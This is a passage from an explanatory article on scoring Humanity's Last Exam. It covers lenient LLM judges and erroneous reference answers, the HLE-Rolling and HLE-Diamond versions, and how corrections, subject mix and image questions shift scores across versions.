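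The lenient judge's score is closer to the truth in this example only because two errors partly cancel. The same leniency would let wrong answers through if the disagreements on the sound questions were less evenly balanced. A judge can also accept a correct answer by ignoring the reference and relying on its own knowledge, as some did in the experiments with replaced references. This helps when the judge is right and the reference is wrong, but hurts when the reverse is true.

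Wrong reference answers complicate the hand-marked samples that evaluators use to estimate a judge's error rates. Markers who follow the reference will count the 36 acceptances as the judge's mistakes, while markers who solve the questions themselves will count the 144 rejections as mistakes instead. Evaluators should tell markers which standard to use and let them flag suspicious references separately, so that errors in the answer key don't count against the judge.

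### HLE-Rolling: a version that keeps changing

The exam's makers have responded to the errors with two new versions. HLE-Rolling is a separate copy of the exam that the Center for AI Safety updates with community feedback. According to the leaderboard page for Phan and colleagues' exam, the version of September 17, 2026 follows a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept private. They want researchers to be able to move to this version when the best models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the questions prevent scores from rising further.

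Correcting reference answers and replacing questions affect scores in opposite directions. Suppose the makers of a 2,500-question exam correct 100 reference answers, and a model that previously got no marks on those questions now gets 60 right. This raises its score by 2.4 percentage points. The makers also replace 100 questions, of which the model solved 90, with 100 others, of which it solves 30. This lowers its score by 2.4 points. The model's score is unchanged, but the exam is more accurate and harder. Reports of HLE-Rolling scores should therefore include the version's date, and scores on versions from different dates are not directly comparable.

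### HLE-Diamond: a smaller exam with a different mix

HLE-Diamond is a fixed set of 1,000 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cleaned and refined with help from research communities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image.

The even split between reasoning and knowledge questions affects overall scores because models are not equally good at both. In the first results from Artificial Analysis, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning. On knowledge, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%, so their overall scores were 68% and 64%. If 70% of the questions had tested reasoning, the same category scores would have given overall scores of 72.0% and 69.6%, narrowing the gap from 4 points to 2.4.

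Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include images, about twice the share in the original exam, and Artificial Analysis no longer leaves them out. It gives models that cannot process images only the text of those questions and counts all 1,000 in the score. If such a model answers 40% of the text-only questions and 5% of the image questions correctly, it scores 30.5%, rather than the 40% it would have scored with the image questions left out.

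The company uses the same judge and the official judge prompt for HLE and HLE-Diamond, but it warns that the scores are not directly comparable. Using the same judge doesn't make scores comparable when the questions differ. A chart that continued a model family's HLE scores with its HLE-Diamond scores would mix the models' progress with the effects of corrected reference answers, a new balance of subjects and additional images.

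### Connecting the old scores to the new ones

To convert scores between two versions of an exam, evaluators need overlap runs, in which the same models take both versions with the same prompts, settings and judge. Zhai and colleagues ran seven models this way. The models gained about 9 points on average, but adding 9 points to every original score would leave DeepSeek about 2 points too low and Gemini 3 Pro about 1 point too high. Evaluators would therefore need several models of different strengths, as they do when the judge changes, and should include some that cannot process images. They should also publish the error that remains after conversion.

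If only the reference answer has changed, a judge can re-grade the stored response against the new answer. Only new or reworded questions need new responses.
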